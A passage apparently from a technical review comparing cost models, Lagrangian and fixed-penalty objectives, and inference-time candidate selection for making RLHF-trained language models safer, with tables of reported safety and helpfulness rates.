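Their measurements are harder to dismiss. In their test of 1,000 examples, Safe RLHF's cost model marked 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. That implies an accuracy of 58%, while Dai and colleagues reported 85% to 96% for theirs, and neither paper explains the difference.

To separate the effects of the cost model and the objective, Pandit and colleagues trained all four combinations. Human evaluators judged the responses to prompts from the team's own collection:

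| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the objective raised safety by 6 points, and changing only the cost model raised it by 11, so measuring harm better mattered more than the choice of optimiser. The penalty also needed tuning. With $\lambda$ between 3 and 10, about half the responses to adversarial prompts were still unsafe. At 30, the cost model rated every response as safe, but many became unhelpful.

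### An average limit or a limit on each response

A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost and still produce many harmful responses. If 90% of responses have a cost of −3 and the other 10% are seriously harmful, with a cost of 20, the average is −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero.

The Safe RLHF baseline in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* may be a real case. Its average harmlessness score was 1.83, yet 32% of its responses were harmful. If the score is the cost with its sign reversed, the average cost was −1.83, which meets a limit of zero. The model had already met that limit before training, so nothing would have pushed the multiplier up.

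Fixed penalties share this weakness, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. Their objective no longer depends on averaging over training steps, but it still averages over responses.

| Method | Stability | What needs tuning | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | No multiplier to oscillate | The weights, often within a narrow band | None |
| Gradient surgery | Prevents harm from conflicts if steps are small and gradients exact | Little, apart from gradient scale | None |
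| Lagrangian training | Can oscillate when steps are large | The limit and the multiplier's step size | Average over responses, if training settles |
| Optimistic primal–dual | Tolerates larger steps | The same as Lagrangian training | Average over responses, if training settles |
| Fixed penalty | No cycle, but can hop across the limit | The limit and the penalty coefficient | Average over responses, if the coefficient is large enough |

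*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF that set stricter limits. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean.

One can also apply the limit when the model answers. Pandit and colleagues sample several candidates and pick the one with the highest $r - \lambda\max\{c-d,\,0\}$, where $d$ is now the highest acceptable cost. If at least one candidate is within the limit and $\lambda$ is large enough, the chosen response can exceed the limit only slightly, according to the cost model. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for a model trained with Safe RLHF.
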